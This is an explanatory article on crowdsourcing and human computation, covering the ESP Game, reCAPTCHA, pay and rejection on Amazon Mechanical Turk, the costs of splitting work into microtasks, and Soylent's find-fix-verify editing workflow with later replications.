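# Crowdsourcing Workflows and the Splitting of Complex Work into Microtasks

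## What human computation is and how it came to attempt complex work

In human computation, people carry out some steps of a procedure that a computer organises. The program assigns items to people, then collects and processes their answers. The people contribute judgments that the program cannot make, such as what a photograph shows or how to read a smudged word. Crowdsourcing is a broader term for giving work to a large, open group over the internet, including a good deal of work that no program directs, such as a public contest for T-shirt designs.

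From about 2009, researchers in human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers) tried to apply human computation to jobs that one person normally does from start to finish, such as editing a text, writing an article, sorting a collection into categories, or programming. They split each job into pieces and paid strangers to work on them for a few minutes each. Their basic techniques came from earlier, much simpler projects in which unpaid people gave one-word answers.

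### Labels from a game, transcripts from a security check

Most images on the web of the early 2000s had no usable description, and no program could write one. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) presented the ESP Game, in which people label images as they play. A server pairs two strangers at random and shows them the same image. Neither sees what the other types. They score when both have typed the same word, and they try to match on as many as 15 images in two and a half minutes. Players are never told to describe the image, but it is all they have in common, so the easiest way to match is to type something that is in it. The matched word becomes a label for the image, already checked by a second person.

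Once a pair agreed on a word, the server listed it as taboo the next time the image came up, so later pairs had to find another word, usually a more specific one. The designers also had to stop players from colluding. The server started games only every 30 seconds, so that friends who logged in together would rarely be paired, and it never paired two players at the same internet address. If a large group agreed to type "a" for every image, the server could match them with recordings of earlier games instead of with each other.

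In four months of 2003, 13,630 people produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images. Von Ahn and Dabbish checked the labels by searching for ten chosen at random, and every image returned fitted its label. They then showed 15 people 20 images, each with the first six words that players had agreed on. On average, the raters said they would use 5.1 of the six words to describe the image to someone who could not see it, and that 0.1 words per image had nothing to do with it. The 20 images came from those with more than five labels, so the test gives little evidence about images on which pairs kept passing.

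Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic raised a different objection in *Rethinking the ESP Game*. Players who want to match type the obvious word, and a language model can often deduce it from the labels already there, so the new label adds little information. Agreement between strangers is good evidence that an answer is not nonsense, but weaker evidence that it is useful. The same problem arises wherever a designer checks work by voting.

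The second project used a chore, the CAPTCHA, which is a test that websites use to tell people from programs, traditionally by having them retype a row of distorted characters. In 2008, *reCAPTCHA*, by von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, described a version that helped to digitise old books and newspapers. Optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns a scanned page into text, failed on about a fifth of the words in faded older print. The system ran two OCR programs over each page and set aside every word that they read differently or that was not in an English dictionary. A website visitor then saw one of these doubtful words and a control word whose answer the system already had. Anyone who typed the control word correctly passed as human, and the system recorded their other answer as a plausible guess.

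Each human guess counted as one vote and each OCR guess as half a vote. A spelling needed 2.5 votes to win, so two people who agreed with one of the programs could settle a word, as could three people who agreed with each other but with neither program. About 68 percent of the words needed only two human answers. In a year, visitors deciphered more than 440 million words. On a sample of 24,080 words from the *New York Times* archive, the system got 99.1 percent right, compared with 83.5 percent for a standard OCR program. It made 216 errors, while the reference transcript typed by two professionals contained 189 before correction.

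This result is surprising because a professional transcriber reads each word in its sentence, while the website visitors saw it alone. Several independent readings made up for the missing context, but they could not make up for mistakes in dividing the page into words. The most common errors arose when the OCR software aligned or separated words wrongly. Sometimes both programs missed a word altogether, so no visitor saw it and none could restore it. A mistake in an early step that spoils the steps built on it is called a cascading error, and a longer procedure has more places where one can start.

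### Mechanical Turk: the market and its rules

Few jobs fit into a game or a login form, but people can be paid to do the others. Amazon opened Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a general market for small paid tasks, in November 2005, according to Communications of the ACM. Amazon named it after an eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. Most of the experiments on splitting complex work ran on MTurk.

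A requester posts and pays for tasks, and a worker does them. The requester writes a web form with instructions and a space for the answer, loads the items to process, and sets a price. Each unit of work is called a "human intelligence task", or HIT. The general term is microtask, meaning a self-contained piece of work that takes seconds to a few minutes and needs no knowledge of the whole job. The requester can restrict a task to workers who are from certain countries, have passed a test, or have a high approval rating, meaning the share of their past tasks that requesters approved. A qualified worker accepts the task, then either submits an answer or returns the task unfinished for no pay. The requester has 30 days to approve or reject a submission, after which Amazon approves it automatically.

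When a requester rejected a worker's submission, the worker lost the fee and their approval rating fell, which hid better tasks from them. Irani and Silberman explain in *Turkopticon* (2013) that the requester could still use the work, because the participation agreement gave requesters full rights over everything workers submitted, rejected or not. Amazon did not require requesters to answer complaints. One large requester told Irani that reading a worker's email took time worth more than he had paid for the task. When Irani and Silberman asked workers to draft a "bill of rights", 35 of the 67 who replied said that requesters regularly rejected their work unfairly or arbitrarily. In response, the two researchers built Turkopticon, a browser extension that let workers rate requesters on pay, fairness, promptness and communication, and see one another's ratings beside the tasks on offer.

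Records of actual work, by contrast, show few rejections. Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, analysed logs from 2,676 workers who had installed a browser plugin, covering 3.8 million tasks between September 2014 and January 2017. They knew the outcome of a little under a third of these tasks, of which requesters had rejected 0.6 percent. Both findings can be true, because workers who fear for their rating may return a doubtful task rather than submit it, as Hara and colleagues suggest, and someone who does hundreds of tasks a week would still have work rejected regularly at a rate of one task in 170.

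Hara and colleagues used the logs to calculate hourly earnings in three ways, because workers often hold several tasks open at once and spend time between tasks looking for the next. The median worker earned between $1.77 and $2.11 an hour, depending on the method, and only about 4 percent earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. Unpaid time was part of the reason. Returned tasks took up almost a third of all the hours logged, though that share is probably too high, because half of these tasks lasted under half a minute while the average was over six minutes, which suggests that workers left some of them open and walked away. A bigger cause was that a small number of low-paying requesters posted a very large share of the tasks, even though the average requester paid $11.58 an hour. The sample consists of volunteers who wanted a tool for tracking their wages, so it may not represent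 everyone on the site.

Across 13,449 groups of tasks on the market in February 2010, the most common price per task was three cents. Some years later, Hara and colleagues measured a median time of 41 seconds per submitted task. At that speed, three cents a task comes to about $2.60 an hour, not counting unpaid time.

In the surveys that Irani and Silberman cite, 46.8 percent of the workers lived in the United States. Many others lived in India, where $2 an hour could seem generous. Some of the workers who wrote to the two researchers needed the money for rent or groceries, and about as many did the tasks for fun or to kill time.

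Anyone who wanted to build something larger out of this labour had to design around its limits. A worker paid three cents will not study ten pages of background, so the instructions for each step have to fit on one screen. The requester does not know the workers and cannot afford to talk with them, so quality control has to be automatic. The two usual methods came from the unpaid projects. One is to mix in questions with known answers, like reCAPTCHA's control word. The other is to put the same question to several workers and discard the answers that disagree with the majority, which is a paid version of the ESP Game's rule. This repetition is cheap, since five answers to a three-cent question cost fifteen cents before Amazon's commission. Because a worker can leave at any moment and may never come back, each page has to include everything the next worker needs to know about the previous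 steps.

### From single answers to workflows

MTurk came with a programming interface that let software post tasks and read the answers. To a programmer, asking a person a question then looked much like calling a function. Technologists joked about a "Remote Person Call", after the remote procedure call by which one computer runs code on another. A program could also use one worker's answer to build the next worker's question.

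The transcription company CastingWords worked this way early on. It cut a recording into overlapping segments, had workers on MTurk transcribe each one, had other workers verify the transcripts, and used software to join the results. This is a workflow, a set of linked steps in which one worker's output becomes another worker's input. Cutting up the recording is decomposition, the division of a task into subtasks whose results the requester later combines. Checking the transcripts is verification, in which people judge what others have produced. When several workers answer the same question, the designer also needs an aggregation rule to turn their answers into one, such as reCAPTCHA's threshold of 2.5 votes.

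A recording is easy to divide among transcribers because it can be split by time, and each transcriber needs to hear only a few seconds on either side of a segment. An article is harder to divide because someone has to decide what the sections are, and the writer of the third section should know what the second already covers. Global context is what a worker needs to know about the whole task to do one part of it well, and microtasks by their nature provide very little of it.

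Researchers still tried to use crowds for complex work. In 2010, Soylent had paid workers carry out editing commands in a word processor, and within about a year other groups had crowds drafting encyclopedia-style articles. Researchers call such programs crowd-powered systems, meaning software that recruits workers over the internet while it runs and uses their answers in what it does for its user.

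According to Virginia Tech's summary of *The Future of Crowd Work*, Kittur, Nickerson and colleagues (2013) reviewed more than a hundred papers and drew on a survey of 104 workers in the United States and India. They hoped that a global workforce could complete complex tasks on demand, and that this would benefit productivity, social mobility and the global economy. But they feared that crowd work would settle into "assembly-line piecework", and asked whether they could foresee a crowd workplace in which they would want their own children to take part. Kittur told Carnegie Mellon University (2013) that the birth of his daughter had prompted the question. They called for research on, among other things, better ways for workers to collaborate and build reputations, both of which MTurk's design made difficult.

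The hope and the fear both depend on decomposition. If a market like MTurk can handle complex work, it can offer more work, some of which may be interesting. But the usual method is to split complex work into pieces too small to be interesting.

### What became of the market

Amazon stopped taking new Mechanical Turk customers on July 30, 2026, as The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* reported, and closed the service for good on September 30, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026). TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) noted that Amazon gave no specific reason. Krista Pawloski, who had worked on the site since 2008 and became an organiser of Turkopticon, wrote in In These Times' *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race* that Amazon had been quietly withdrawing for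 years while rival platforms took its share. Customers had also begun to doubt what they were buying, since some workers were passing their tasks to language models. The Decoder added that AI laboratories now tend to hire vetted experts through specialised vendors, rather than an anonymous crowd at three cents a task. Researchers can no longer repeat the MTurk experiments on the market where they were first run.

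Some researchers are now trying to replace crowd workers with large language models. *On replacing humans with human simulators in human-in-the-loop systems* (2025) surveys these attempts in interactive systems and compares two voice assistants for open conversation, one run by people and one by a model. Both had trouble with speech-recognition errors and interrupted conversations, but each also faced problems that were rare in the other, so a workflow built for people does not automatically suit a model.

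The old crowd workflows also bear on factored cognition, the more general hypothesis that many short, separate contributions, each made with little context, can add up to complex thinking. They put something close to this idea into practice, with paid strangers doing real jobs.

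## Deciding whether and how finely to split a task

A requester can give a large job to one worker, have several workers each do all of it and keep the best version, or split it into pieces. A requester who splits the job must also choose the size of the pieces, which can range from a page of text to a comparison between two items.

Splitting a job breaks it into short steps, and different people usually do them. These two changes have different effects, and one experiment isolated the effect of short steps by having each person do every step alone.

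### The same person, the whole job or short steps

For *Break It Down* (2015), Cheng, Teevan and colleagues recruited 110 people in the United States through a crowd-work vendor and paid them $3 each. Each participant either added up the ten prices on a scanned receipt, sorted seven lines of text, or transcribed about 30 seconds of an audiobook. They did their task four times in random order, twice whole and twice split, with and without interruptions each way.

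In the split version of the receipt job, participants saw one price at a time and added it to a running total. The sorting job was to put seven lines of ten numbers in order of how many odd numbers each contained. Participants either dragged all the lines into place or compared two at a time while a program worked out the order from their answers. For the transcription, the researchers cut the recording into five parts at natural pauses. In the interrupted versions, a sum appeared eight times, roughly ten seconds apart, and blocked the screen until the participant picked the right answer. The researchers did not count the time spent on these sums toward the total time.

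The split versions took longer overall. Without interruptions, splitting a receipt added about 42 seconds according to the paper's text, but about 19 seconds according to its statistical model, on top of about 55 seconds for the whole version. Sorting also took significantly longer in pieces, but transcription did not. Participants transcribing the whole recording started, paused or stopped it a median of 5.3 times, so they were probably already working in parts.

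Participants made fewer errors in the split versions of all three jobs. In the model, they got the total wrong on about one in ten whole receipts and about one in twenty split ones. The estimate for receipts alone is imprecise, but the difference across the three jobs is very unlikely to be due to chance. On average, 77 percent of participants said the split version was easier, and they rated its mental workload 6 to 9 percent lower. Interruptions clearly slowed people down on the whole receipt but made little difference to the split versions. Across all three jobs, though, the evidence that splitting protects against interruptions was weak, and interruptions had no measurable effect on errors.

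Part of the gain in accuracy may have come from a better method. Someone adding ten prices in their head can lose their place, whereas the split version made participants write down every subtotal. Cheng and colleagues suggest this explanation, and they doubt that splitting would help people sort only three lines, which a person can hold in memory. A worker given the whole receipt and told to write down subtotals might do just as well. All three jobs also had right answers and obvious places to split them, and nobody had to continue a stranger's unfinished work.

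### Waiting and switching

Those participants worked through their steps in one sitting. On an open market, a new task has to wait until someone accepts it, and a worker new to that kind of task may have to read a tutorial or pass a test first. *CLAMShell* (2015), which includes a study of about 60,000 tasks for labelling medical abstracts on MTurk, counts both delays as part of the time a task takes. A step that needs every result from the previous step also has to wait for that step's slowest worker.

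Gaps between tasks can affect how well people work as well as how long the work takes. According to *Chain Reactions* (Cai, Iqbal and Teevan, 2016), *The Effects of Sequence and Delay on Crowd Work* (Lasecki, Rzeszotarski and colleagues, 2015) found that workers can perform worse when delays or other microtasks interrupt a run of work. An earlier technical report by the same group, cited by Cheng and colleagues, found that work took far longer in total with breaks between microtasks than without them.

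Cai and colleagues had crowd workers edit single sentences and varied the order of the tasks. Workers did easy tasks, such as correcting punctuation, faster after another task of the same kind. They found hard tasks, such as paraphrasing a sentence for a five-year-old, less demanding when they had just worked on the same text. They also started hard tasks sooner after easier ones, but did not finish them faster or better. This suggests that a designer can split easy work very finely, as long as each worker gets a long run of one kind of task. For harder work, it makes more sense to use larger pieces that keep a worker on the same passage.

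Workers on MTurk chose their own tasks and seem to have preferred large batches. Difallah, Demartini and Cudré-Mauroux (2016), in *Scheduling Human Intelligence Tasks in Multi-Tenant Crowd-Powered Systems*, analysed the market's one-cent tasks over three months in early 2014. Most batches held ten tasks or fewer, but workers completed most of their tasks in the large batches. The researchers suggest that a large batch lets a worker earn more without finding and learning a new kind of task. Even in large batches, the last few tasks took much longer to complete than the rest. A workflow with many different steps, each needed only a few times, produces the small batches that workers tend to pass over.

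Difallah and colleagues tried to get around this by putting different kinds of tasks, similar in difficulty and pay, into one large posting. A scheduling program then chose each worker's next task. The drawback is that whenever the kind of task changes, the worker has to adapt to new instructions and a new form, which the researchers call a context switch.

### Colleagues writing in pieces

Workers hired through a crowdsourcing market usually know nothing about the job as a whole. In *Supporting Collaborative Writing with Microtasks* (2016), Teevan, Iqbal and von Veh studied people who were familiar with the whole job. They asked 19 Microsoft employees, in six groups of colleagues, to write reports about their own projects with a program called MicroWriter.

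Participants typed ideas of a sentence or two. They then labelled each idea, merged labels that meant the same thing, and chose which of the merged labels fitted each idea. MicroWriter used the labels to sort the ideas into small sets. One person turned each set into a paragraph without considering the rest of the report, and MicroWriter put the paragraphs in order. All but one of the participants sat with their group until the writing stage, when they worked separately in their own time.

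The six reports ran from 234 to 1,160 words. Of the 14 participants who answered a survey, 13 felt they had contributed. Seven agreed the report was a useful starting point, and nobody disagreed. Twelve enjoyed producing ideas and eight enjoyed writing paragraphs, but ten disliked merging the labels and only one liked it. The groups merged the labels together on a shared screen, and this was the step in which they had to deal with everyone's work at once. One group had 89 ideas and 57 labels.

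While labelling ideas in MicroWriter, participants needed to ask colleagues what some of the ideas meant, but strangers on MTurk would have had nobody to ask. MicroWriter then showed the labels for merging without the ideas they came from, and participants sometimes could not tell what they had meant by their own labels. The program also locked the outline once writing began, because changing the groups of ideas would have invalidated paragraphs already written. A single author can much more easily change the plan halfway through.

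The researchers also used MicroWriter for the discussion section of their own paper. They turned 61 ideas into 20 paragraphs, then tightened the text and merged related paragraphs by hand. They had no comparison group because they thought topics and groups varied too much for a numerical comparison with ordinary writing tools. The study gives no evidence that the reports were better or quicker to write than with those tools. It is more useful for showing where people missed the context that the program had removed.

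### What smaller pieces save and what they cost

Smaller pieces demand less of each worker. Someone who could not write a whole article may be able to find one fact for it, and someone with two minutes to spare can finish a two-minute task. If a worker leaves, the requester loses only a small piece of work. Requesters can also still afford the usual quality check, which is to give the same work to several people.

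Against this, every piece needs instructions, and someone has to pass on the results and put them together. Suppose that a job takes *W* minutes of actual work, that each of *n* pieces adds *h* minutes for finding the task and reading the instructions, and that merging takes *M(n)* minutes. The total is then

*W* + *n* × *h* + *M(n)*.

If each piece adds half a minute of overhead, splitting an hour's work into six pieces adds three minutes and splitting it into 120 adds an hour, not counting the time to merge the results. The overhead shrinks if one worker does many pieces of the same kind, because they read the instructions only once. Splitting a job into many similar pieces therefore adds less overhead than splitting it into many different steps.

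Merging takes more work when the pieces depend more on one another. A running total needs no merging. In an article, any two paragraphs may repeat or contradict each other, so an article of *n* paragraphs has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to check, which is 10 pairs for five paragraphs and 190 for twenty. An editor can avoid checking each pair separately by reading the whole article, but that job is no longer a microtask.

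### What a fair comparison requires

Whether a workflow seems worth these costs can depend on what it is compared with. A workflow that employs ten people will often beat one person paid a tenth of its budget, so a fair test gives each alternative the same budget. It should include a single worker who receives all the money, since better pay may attract someone more skilled or buy more of their time. It should also include several workers who each do the whole job without any structure, with part of the budget spent on choosing the best result.

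Workers on the split and unsplit versions need to come from the same pool, with the same entry tests and approval ratings. Otherwise the test may only show that selected workers do better than unselected ones. The study by Cheng and colleagues handles this well because each person did both versions. It is weaker on cost, since the split receipts took longer and would have cost more for an employer paying by the hour.

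The test also needs several inputs, such as different articles or photographs. A hundred people rating one article can establish how good that article is, but not whether the workflow would do as well on the next topic. The raters should not know which method produced which result.

Finally, the researcher should count the designer's effort, which includes writing instructions for every step, testing them, discarding the versions that fail and repairing results that do not fit together. The workers who do the whole task alone for comparison should also get tested and improved instructions, since otherwise the workflow has an unfair advantage.

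Suppose a requester wants short articles, which blind raters score from 1 to 10. A single worker charges 50 cents per article, and such articles average 5.0. A workflow costs $3 per article and averages 6.2. For the same $3, the requester could buy five complete articles at 50 cents each and spend the remaining 50 cents on ten ratings at five cents each, two per article, to choose the best. If the scores of single articles are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5, the best of five will average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, or 6.7, which is higher than the workflow's average.

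| Method | Cost | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| One worker | $0.50 | 5.0 |
| Workflow | $3.00 | 6.2 |
| Best of five, chosen by perfect raters | $3.00 | 6.7 |
| Best of five, chosen by ratings that correlate 0.5 with true quality | $3.00 | 5.9 |

The workflow beats a single cheap worker, but it loses to spending the same budget on several whole articles and choosing the best, provided that the ratings used to choose are accurate enough. In this example, the two methods tie when the ratings have a correlation of about 0.7 with true quality. The result also depends on how much workers differ. If the standard deviation were 0.5, even perfect raters would choose articles averaging only 5.6, and the workflow would win. Choosing the best also requires workers who will take on the whole job, and one research group could get a table comparing cars only by splitting the work.

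Design costs can reverse the result again. If the designer spent 20 hours on the workflow at $40 an hour, that adds $8 to each of the first 100 articles, bringing the price to $11. At that price, the requester could consider hiring a more skilled writer or, for a larger job, a small team of experts. Over 10,000 articles, the same design work adds eight cents to each.

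## Editing text by finding, fixing and verifying

Editing is harder to split than adding up a receipt, because each sentence has to fit the ones around it. *Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) described an add-in for Microsoft Word that sent editing work to people on MTurk. A writer selected some text and chose one of three commands. Shortn returned a shorter version, Crowdproof returned corrections to spelling, grammar and style, and the Human Macro sent workers any instruction the writer typed, such as changing a story to the present tense. Shortn and Crowdproof both used a workflow called find-fix-verify, in which some workers mark the passages that need attention, others rewrite them, and a final group votes on the rewrites.

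### What goes wrong when workers edit freely

The researchers ran 2,256 tasks with 8,809 workers for the project before publishing. They concluded that when workers edited a text directly, roughly 30 percent of the results were poor, and they called this the "30% rule".

Bernstein and colleagues described two extreme types of worker. The "Lazy Turker" does the least that will earn the payment. Asked to correct an error-filled school essay on *Of Mice and Men*, one worker inserted a single letter to fix one misspelling. The "Eager Beaver" does too much. Asked to reword a phrase in the same essay, one worker put ten adjectives in a row where the sentence needed one, which made it ungrammatical. The researchers thought both types were trying to show the requester that they had done the job. Other workers introduced mistakes, such as shortening the book's title to *Of Mice* or calling the novel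 a movie. Neither control questions nor majority votes catch such faults, because a sentence has many acceptable rewrites and two people rarely produce the same one.

Tests of the Human Macro, which did not use find-fix-verify, show how often workers made errors without it. Five students and five administrative staff each saw an example input and output for one of five jobs and wrote instructions for it. One of the researchers wrote instructions for all five jobs, and five workers carried out each request. On average, 88 percent of the workers understood the request and made an honest attempt, but only 71 percent of the results were flawless. Some workers missed one verb when changing a passage to the present tense, an error that a writer could easily overlook.

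The researcher knew MTurk well, but his instructions worked no better than the staff's, so better instructions may not solve the problem. His instructions produced a larger share of flawless results on one job, the same share on another and a smaller share on three. With so few workers per request, these differences may be due to chance.

The 30 percent figure is only a rough guide. In the tests of the other two commands, 29 percent of the suggested shortenings and 45 percent of the suggested corrections were ungrammatical.

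### How the shortening workflow works

Shortn split the text into paragraphs and handled each one separately. In the Find stage, ten workers each marked at least one phrase or sentence that could be shorter. A passage went on to the next stage if at least 20 percent of the workers (two of the ten) had marked it.

In the Fix stage, five workers saw the whole paragraph with the passage highlighted, but could edit only the part that contained the passage. Each wrote a shorter version and said whether the passage could be cut entirely.

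In the Verify stage, five new workers compared the rewrites, with the changes shown in colour. Each had to pick at least one rewrite with a serious problem of spelling, grammar or style, and at least one that significantly changed the meaning. The program discarded the rewrites that a majority rejected. It kept workers who had written rewrites out of this stage, so nobody voted on their own work.

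Separating finding from fixing costs more than having one worker do both in a single step, but it stops workers who want to do the minimum from choosing the easiest problem and leaving the rest. Once the Find stage has picked the passages, the program can assign those workers a harder one. The separation also makes the results easier to combine. If five people each edited the whole paragraph, the program would not know which of their edits dealt with the same problem. When five people rewrite the same marked passage, the program can offer the writer a list of alternatives.

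The 20 percent threshold is low, so that the program does not miss too many useful passages. Suppose that each worker has the same chance of marking a passage and decides independently. With ten workers, the probability that at least two mark it is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ − 10*p*(1 − *p*)⁹,

where *p* is the chance that any one worker marks it. The program did not always wait for ten workers, however. If a stage ran too long, it moved on with as few as six markings. The amount that the researchers paid for this stage in their test suggests an average of about seven per paragraph, in which case two markings were still necessary.

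| Chance that each worker marks the passage | Passes with ten workers | Passes with seven workers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 4% |
| 20% | 62% | 42% |
| 50% | 99% | 94% |

A passage that half the workers notice almost always passes the threshold. A passage that only a fifth of them notice is much less certain to pass, and the program misses it more often than not if it stops at seven workers. Some phrases that need no change also pass. If a paragraph has 20 such phrases, and each of ten workers has a 5 percent chance of marking each one, between one and two will pass on average. The requester then pays workers to rewrite those phrases and vote on the rewrites.

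Asking for several rewrites guards against poor ones in the next stage. If 30 percent of rewrites are bad and workers fail independently, all five rewrites of a passage will be bad about once in 400 passages. With three rewrites, the minimum the program accepted, this happens about once in 37. But workers do not always fail independently. If a passage contains a glaring error and a subtle one, all five workers may correct only the glaring one.

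After the vote, the writer moved a slider to choose a length. For each marked passage, the program could keep the original, use any surviving rewrite or, if the workers had agreed to delete it, leave it out. It looked for the longest combination that did not exceed the chosen length. This is a form of the knapsack problem, which is to fill a bag as full as possible without exceeding a weight limit. Ten passages with four options each have more than a million combinations. A program can use dynamic programming to avoid trying them all, going through the passages one at a time and recording the total lengths it can reach so far.

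Suppose a paragraph of 300 characters has two marked passages. Passage A has 60 characters, and workers have written versions with 45 and 30. Passage B has 40 characters, and the program can replace it with a version of 25 or delete it. If the limit is 260 characters, the closest fit keeps all of A and deletes B. If the writer lowers the limit to 255, the closest fit uses the 30-character version of A and the 25-character version of B. A phrase can therefore disappear at one slider setting and return at a shorter one. The program chooses by length alone, so its choice may not be the combination that reads best.

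### What shortening achieved, and what it cost

Bernstein and colleagues tested Shortn on 24 paragraphs from five texts, including a blog post, a rambling email and dense technical writing. They measured the shortest version of each text that the surviving rewrites allowed. The email shrank to 78 percent of its original length and a draft research paper to 90 percent, with the other three in between. Most cuts removed padding, such as "are going to have to". When the researchers ran the blog post through Shortn three more times, it shrank to less than half its length. They thought it was still readable and had kept its main content, but they did not report ratings from independent readers for any of the texts.

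Workers earned 8 cents for marking passages, 5 cents for a rewrite and 4 cents for a vote. An average paragraph cost $1.41: 55 cents to find about two passages, 48 cents for the rewrites and 38 cents for the votes. The researchers estimated that it would have cost 30 cents at one cent per task. In their experience, lower pay slowed the later stages without making the work worse. The writer paid for all the rewrites, including those that were not used in the final text.

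Most of the delay came from waiting for workers to find and accept the tasks. Across the three stages, the median waits totalled 18.5 minutes and the median working times 118 seconds. These totals count one typical worker per stage, but each stage needs several. A whole paragraph took between 44 and 84 minutes in four of the texts, and between two and eight hours in the technical one. Bernstein and colleagues expected the waits to shrink as the market grew. In a commentary on their work, Kittur (2015) wrote that methods such as paying people to stand by had since cut the time to recruit a worker from minutes to seconds.

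### What proofreading found and missed

To test Crowdproof, the researchers chose five texts and counted 49 errors in them. Workers marked passages containing 33 of the errors, or 67 percent, and the workflow corrected 29. Word's grammar checker found 15. Together, Crowdproof and Word found 82 percent. The paper's conclusion describes this as "finding and correcting" 82 percent, but the figure includes errors that the crowd or Word only pointed out.

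The comparison with Word is also less favourable to the crowd than it first appears. The researchers had chosen one of the five texts because it passed Word's checker despite containing nine errors, all of which the workers found. On the other four texts, the workers found 24 of 40 errors and Word found 15. They often caught different errors, so it made sense to use both. Crowdproof later found a grammatical error in the *Soylent* paper that Word, eight authors and six reviewers had missed.

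The four errors that workers found but did not correct were all in passages with at least one other error, and the workers fixed only the more noticeable one. Some mistakes required knowledge that the workers lacked. In a text by a second-language writer, for example, they did not know the term GUI (graphical user interface), so they could not tell that the author meant "GUIs". They also replaced the triple dashes in a draft paper, although its author evidently preferred them. Bernstein and colleagues did not report how often workers changed something that was already correct. Crowdproof cost an average of $3.40 per paragraph, partly because the researchers had chosen paragraphs with many errors.

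### Are workers better at checking than at writing?

The Verify stage depends on workers recognising a bad rewrite more reliably than they can write a good one. Bernstein and colleagues wrote that workers were "anecdotally" better at vetting suggestions than at producing them, and later wrote that the proofreading results supported this. Their shortening results allow a direct test, because they checked the grammar of all 126 suggested rewrites and compared it with the workers' votes.

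| | Ungrammatical | Grammatical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters removed | 19 | 15 | 34 |
| Voters kept | 18 | 74 | 92 |
| Total | 37 | 89 | 126 |

The voters removed 34 rewrites, including about half of the ungrammatical ones but also 15 grammatical ones. The share of bad rewrites fell from 29 percent before the vote to about 20 percent after it. The voters did better than chance, since removing 34 rewrites at random would have caught only about ten of the bad ones. But they made 33 mistakes in all, compared with 37 if every rewrite had been approved. The paper gives the voters' error rate as 26.1 percent and the total number of rewrites as 137. The total must be a slip, because 33 out of 137 is 24.1 percent, while 33 out of 126 is very close to 26.1 percent.

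These numbers may somewhat understate how well the voters did. Voters also had to reject rewrites that changed the meaning, and some of the 15 grammatical sentences may have deserved rejection for that reason. The instructions told each voter to pick at least one rewrite with a language problem and one with a changed meaning, even if all of them were fine. But each decision combined several votes, so the figures do not show that a single worker was good at checking.

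Losing a good rewrite does little harm if another one survives the vote, but a bad rewrite that survives can end up in the writer's document. Of the 37 bad rewrites, 18 survived. Word's grammar checker caught 13 of the 37, and Word and the voters together caught 24.

The proofreading results are more encouraging. Workers suggested 62 different corrections, 28 of them ungrammatical, but voting still led to a successful correction for 29 of the 33 errors that workers had found. Voters in Crowdproof chose the best of several suggestions, whereas those in Shortn had to reject every bad one. Choosing the best is easier because a voter who recognises one good correction does not need to judge the others accurately. *Soylent* therefore supports using workers to choose the best suggestion more than using them to screen out errors.

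How well people can check an answer also depends on the task. Amir, Amir and colleagues (2018), in *The more the merrier?*, use the term demonstrability for how well group members can recognise a correct solution, and distinguish the difficulty of checking a solution from that of finding it. Most people can recognise the right spelling of a common word when they see it. It is harder to judge whether a shortened sentence keeps its author's meaning, especially for a stranger who has read only one paragraph.

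### Edits that did not fit together

Some of the worst results came from edits that were reasonable on their own. One technical sentence described two parts of a database key in the same form, with a description followed by a name in brackets. Different workers shortened two passages in this sentence, and neither could see what the other was doing. One cut the name in brackets and the other cut the description, so the two halves of the sentence no longer matched.

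Deletions caused similar trouble. Workers could agree to remove a passage but had no chance to edit the text around the gap, so the result often had incorrect punctuation or capitalization. Bernstein and colleagues thought that software could correct many of these faults automatically. The mismatched halves would be harder for software to fix, because each edit could be grammatical by itself.

The Verify stage could not catch such problems because its workers judged rewrites of individual passages and never saw the finished paragraph. The program assembled the paragraph only when the writer moved the slider, and each position could produce a different combination, so the writer was the first person to read the result. A requester could pay someone to read one final version, but would then have to choose its length in advance.

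Find-fix-verify suits local changes, such as correcting a verb or trimming a wordy phrase. Kittur named as an important limit that quality can suffer when a change involves a large area or separate areas that depend on each other. The stages also prevent a skilled editor from reorganising a paragraph, because the Fix stage allows changes only around the marked passage.

### The missing comparison and later tests

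Bernstein and colleagues did not compare find-fix-verify with any simpler way of using workers. The $1.41 could have paid one worker for about 40 minutes at $2 an hour, or paid several workers to each edit the whole paragraph and others to choose the best version. The study shows that the workflow can produce useful edits, but not that the three stages were worth their cost.

*Toward the optimized crowdsourcing strategy for OCR post-correction* (2020) compared one-stage and two-stage workflows for correcting errors that OCR software had made in a historical text. The 753 MTurk workers received texts of different lengths, with or without an image of the scanned page. The most accurate arrangement used two stages, paragraph-sized texts and the image. The most efficient used one stage, longer texts and no image.

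Suissa, in *Optimizing OCR Error Correction of Historical Newspapers in Hebrew using Neural Networks*, identifies the two stages as Find and Fix. Unexpectedly, when long texts could not be split, workers produced better quality by proofreading in a single stage than in separate stages. Single-stage proofreading also always took less time. Separating Find from Fix can therefore improve accuracy, but the benefit depends on the text's length. The comparison does not test the Verify stage. OCR correction is also easier to check than shortening, because the scanned page shows what the text should say.

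In *BudgetFix*, Tran-Thanh, Huynh and colleagues (2014) reran Soylent's workflow on MTurk, using 97 sentences with one planted error each. Two thirds of the errors were an added or missing letter, and the rest were grammatical. The workflow corrected 86 sentences, or 89 percent, compared with 59 percent of the errors in the original proofreading test. The new test was easier because each sentence had only one mistake to notice. The workflow cost an average of $1.40 per sentence, about as much as Shortn had cost per paragraph.

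Much of this money went on repeated work. Every passage with enough marks got five fixes, and every different fix got five votes, even when the answer was already clear. Tran-Thanh and colleagues proposed an alternative, BudgetFix, which sends only the passages with nearly as many marks as the most-marked one to be fixed. It then asks for fixes and votes in rounds, drops the weakest candidate after each round, and skips the vote if everyone has suggested the same fix. With one choice of settings, it corrected as many sentences as Soylent's workflow for $1.08 each, and used an average of 3.6 votes instead of 7.6.

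The researchers tried 163 combinations of settings and counted 124 as similar in accuracy to Soylent's workflow, with an average saving of 32 percent. These included combinations that corrected up to seven fewer sentences than Soylent's workflow. Those that corrected exactly as many saved 16 percent on average. *Crowdsourcing Complex Workflows Under Budget Constraints* (Tran-Thanh, 2015) reports an average saving of 45 percent, again at similar accuracy, for a method that divides one budget among several workflows.

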